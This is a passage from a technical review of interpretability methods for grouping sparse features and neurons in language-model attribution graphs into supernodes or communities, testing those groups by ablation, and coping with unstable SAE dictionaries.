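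A lobe is a group of features that are active on similar documents. Li and colleagues did not ablate any lobe, so they don't know whether the model uses a lobe's features together. All the features are in one layer, so they cannot feed into each other within a single pass at one token. Ablating the code lobe would almost certainly harm the model's performance on code more than on English, but that would be unsurprising because the lobe's features are rarely active on English text. A better test would use text that mixes the two, such as programs with long English comments, and compare the effect of ablating the lobe with that of ablating equally active features from outside it.

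### Supernodes and similar roles

Researchers group the features of an attribution graph into supernodes by function. For example, features that detect Texas go in one supernode and features that promote "Austin" go in another. An expert needs one to two hours to annotate a graph. Tools such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) let users define supernodes by hand and intervene on them.

ADAG automates the grouping with spectral clustering. Arora and colleagues applied it to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although it would also work on sparse features. Each neuron gets an attribution profile for each prompt, which records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the scores (logits) of the most likely next tokens.

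For two neurons, let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and b that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on this prompt is the harmonic mean

s = 2ab / (a + b)

which is zero if a or b is zero. ADAG averages s over the prompts where both neurons appear. Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean is high only if both a and b are high. Suppose two neurons respond to "Dallas" in nearly the same way, with a cosine of 0.9, but have partly opposite effects on the output, with a cosine of −0.3. The ordinary average is 0.3, which would still pull them together, but the harmonic mean is 0. Keeping them apart makes interventions more informative, because the effects of ablating both would partly cancel.

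On prompts about state capitals, Arora and colleagues measured the share of within-cluster pairs whose effects had opposite signs on every listed output. With 64 clusters, this share was 0.0% for the harmonic mean and 0.5% and 1.5% for two versions of the ordinary average. It was 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method, applied directly to the profiles.

Two neurons with zero similarity can still end up in the same cluster, because both may be similar to a third. The harmonic mean worked this well only with a form of spectral clustering that corrects for differences in the nodes' total similarity. Without this correction, it left 11.7% of opposing pairs together. The clusters are also not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when nodes resemble their own cluster much more than the nearest other one, was only 0.19.

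### Similar roles are not dense interactions

Supernodes group nodes that play similar roles, whereas community detection by Q groups nodes that interact densely, so the two methods can group the same four features differently.

Suppose features T1 and T2 respond to "Dallas", and each adds 3 to the score of "Texas". Features C1 and C2 each add 4 to the score of "Austin". C1 gets a quarter of its activation from T1 and the rest directly from the word "capital", and C2 gets the same shares from T2 and "capital". The only edges among the four features are T1–C1 and T2–C2, each with a strength of 1.

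| Groups | Q | ADAG similarity within groups |
|---|---|---|
| T1 with C1, T2 with C2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| T1 with T2, C1 with C2 | −0.50 | 1 |

Maximising modularity (Q) recovers the two separate routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". ADAG's measure pairs features with the same role, even though no edge connects them.

Ablation gives different results too. The intact scores are 8 for "Austin" and 6 for "Texas". Removing C1 and C2 leaves scores of 0 and 6, so the answer becomes "Texas". Removing T1 and C1 leaves 4 and 3, and the answer is still "Austin" because the other route is a complete copy. A supernode can therefore pass an ablation test in a graph where its members don't interact, so passing doesn't show whether the graph has a high Q.

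### Interventions on supernodes

Arora and colleagues ablated ADAG's clusters in a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The intact model answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Removing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%, much like removing C1 and C2 in the example. On a question about California, removing the same cluster changed "Sacramento" to "California". Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

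Removing most other clusters made little difference. Removing the Las Vegas cluster left "Austin" at 96.9%, as expected if that cluster matters only for questions about Nevada. But the detailed results cover three prompts, none about Las Vegas, so they don't show whether removing the cluster impairs answers about Las Vegas, which a double dissociation would require. Some clusters related to the question also mattered little. On the question about California, removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left "Sacramento" at 89.1%.

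The researchers also analysed a prompt that sometimes makes the model give dangerous advice about taking pills. They divided the neurons into 20 clusters and generated 50 answers for each intervention:

| Cluster label | Neurons | Harmful answers after removal | Harmful answers after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
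| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters have strong effects in opposite directions when removed or doubled. The last two show that a cluster's label can be a poor guide to its effect. Harmful answers disappeared when the "safety deflection" cluster was removed and doubled when the "unsafe advice" cluster was removed, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. It is also hard to know how unusual any of these effects are without random groups of neurons for comparison.

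Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, included such controls. They used features from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, in Gemma 2 2B. Their method tests each feature on four or five related prompts and uses fixed rules to assign it a role. For example, a feature might always fire on "Texas", or fire just before the model names a capital. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

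To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one entity and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model gave the other entity's answer. Each random group had the same number of features in each layer. The random groups also got the same search for the best strength and the best combination of groups:

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
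| Author of a fictional character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the most influential features in the graph instead, with the same total influence, succeeded on only about 4% of pairs in the first two tasks, so the labels provide information that influence alone does not. However, these controls are easy to beat, because some labelled groups contain features that promote the target answer, and random features would not be expected to produce it.

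Human-made groups are a stronger baseline, but they existed only for the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo therefore tested both those groups and their own by trying to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with their groups and for 38 with the human-made ones.

In three of the four tasks, the random groups suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they didn't move the model towards the intended answer. A test that measured only the loss of the correct answer would therefore have ranked the random groups higher in those tasks.

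Language models can also group features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B. It then used the descriptions to sort some of the features into supernodes, added the rest in batches, and revised the result. Processing a graph of about 80 features costs around five cents.

Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that people had annotated to test whether a language model could use a supernode's description to pick out its one member among ten features. The model succeeded 81% of the time when the pipeline had grouped the 50 most influential features, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random groups. This comparison favours the pipeline because the test is based on the same feature descriptions that the pipeline uses to form groups. In a second test, which used text that activates the features,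 the pipeline and human groups both scored about 82%.

For two-step questions about capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 graphs. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. But the pipeline ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position, so it can group features with similar descriptions even if they act at different stages of the computation. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found.

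Features could also be clustered by how ablating each one changes the output. Hoang and colleagues measured these changes but did not group features that share an effect. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and classified the shape of its effects. Few features pushed the output in the same direction every time. Of the features linked to the country of a city, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did so, as did three of the 239 features linked to copying and similar operations.

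A copying feature may promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so comparing two such features by their average effects could miss their common role. ADAG avoids this by comparing neurons within each prompt before averaging. Its groups still apply only to the kinds of prompt it has analysed.

### Dependence on the dictionary

Sparse features depend on how researchers train the dictionary, whereas a trained network's neurons are fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of features were shared across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active on each input were less stable than ReLU SAEs with a penalty on feature activity.

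To decide which features are shared, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches them one to one by cosine similarity, separately for the directions that detect a feature and those that write it back. Under its strict criterion, a feature is shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and both similarities are above 0.7.

Feature instability affects edges more than nodes, because an edge can recur only if both of its nodes do. If 30% of the features in each of two layers recurred independently after retraining, only 9% of the possible edges between those layers would have counterparts in the new graph. Stability also depends on how many features the SAE keeps active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with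 256. Statistics from one training run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so researchers could check whether a community depends on features that are likely to be unstable.

The strongest structure may be more reliable than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but together they can span a low-dimensional space that recurs across seeds, even though each SAE divides that space into different features. Two dictionaries could therefore have the same community with different members. Comparing the spaces that communities span would reveal a match that comparing lists of features would miss.

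Larger dictionaries cause a related problem called feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrow ones. Suppose a feature for China in one layer corresponds to two in the next, one for Chinese politics and one for Chinese food, each active half of the times the China feature is. If all three features are rare and equally strong when active, the China feature has a correlation of about 0.71 with each narrow one. A threshold of 0.9 would remove both edges, whereas without the split there would be one edge with a correlation of 1.

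The two narrow features also never fire together, so a co-activation graph may put them in different communities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares such features to place cells in the brain, each of which fires in one part of an animal's surroundings. Many place cells together represent location, but cells for distant places are never active at the same time. Grouping features by role is more likely to keep the two narrow features together if they have the same effect on the output.

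Reconstruction error also complicates ablation, because part of the activation belongs to no feature and therefore to no community. Suppose an activation of 10 consists of 6 from a community, 3 from other features and 1 that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Ablating the community and using the SAE's output leaves 3, a change of 7 that wrongly includes the error. Adding the error back leaves 4, so the change is 6, which is the community's contribution.

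Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output during ablations, so some of the change they measured could come from reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues added the error back when they ablated groups of features. For single features, they compared the ablated reconstruction with the intact one, which also separates the feature's effect from that of the error. Neither method identifies what the error contains. If the error carries part of the mechanism, ablating the community leaves that part in place and makes the community seem less important.

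The groups can also miss much of the influence from the input to the output, even when the graph includes many features. In the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo's supernodes contained 458 of 1,182 features but carried only 53% of that influence. The human-made supernodes contained 21 features and carried 30%.

The type of dictionary can matter as much as the grouping method. When Deng and colleagues repeated their translation analysis with transcoders instead of SAEs, steering succeeded only about 27% of the time. Analyzing neurons directly avoids having to choose a dictionary, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that neuron circuits can be as sparse and faithful as SAE circuits for subject–verb agreement.
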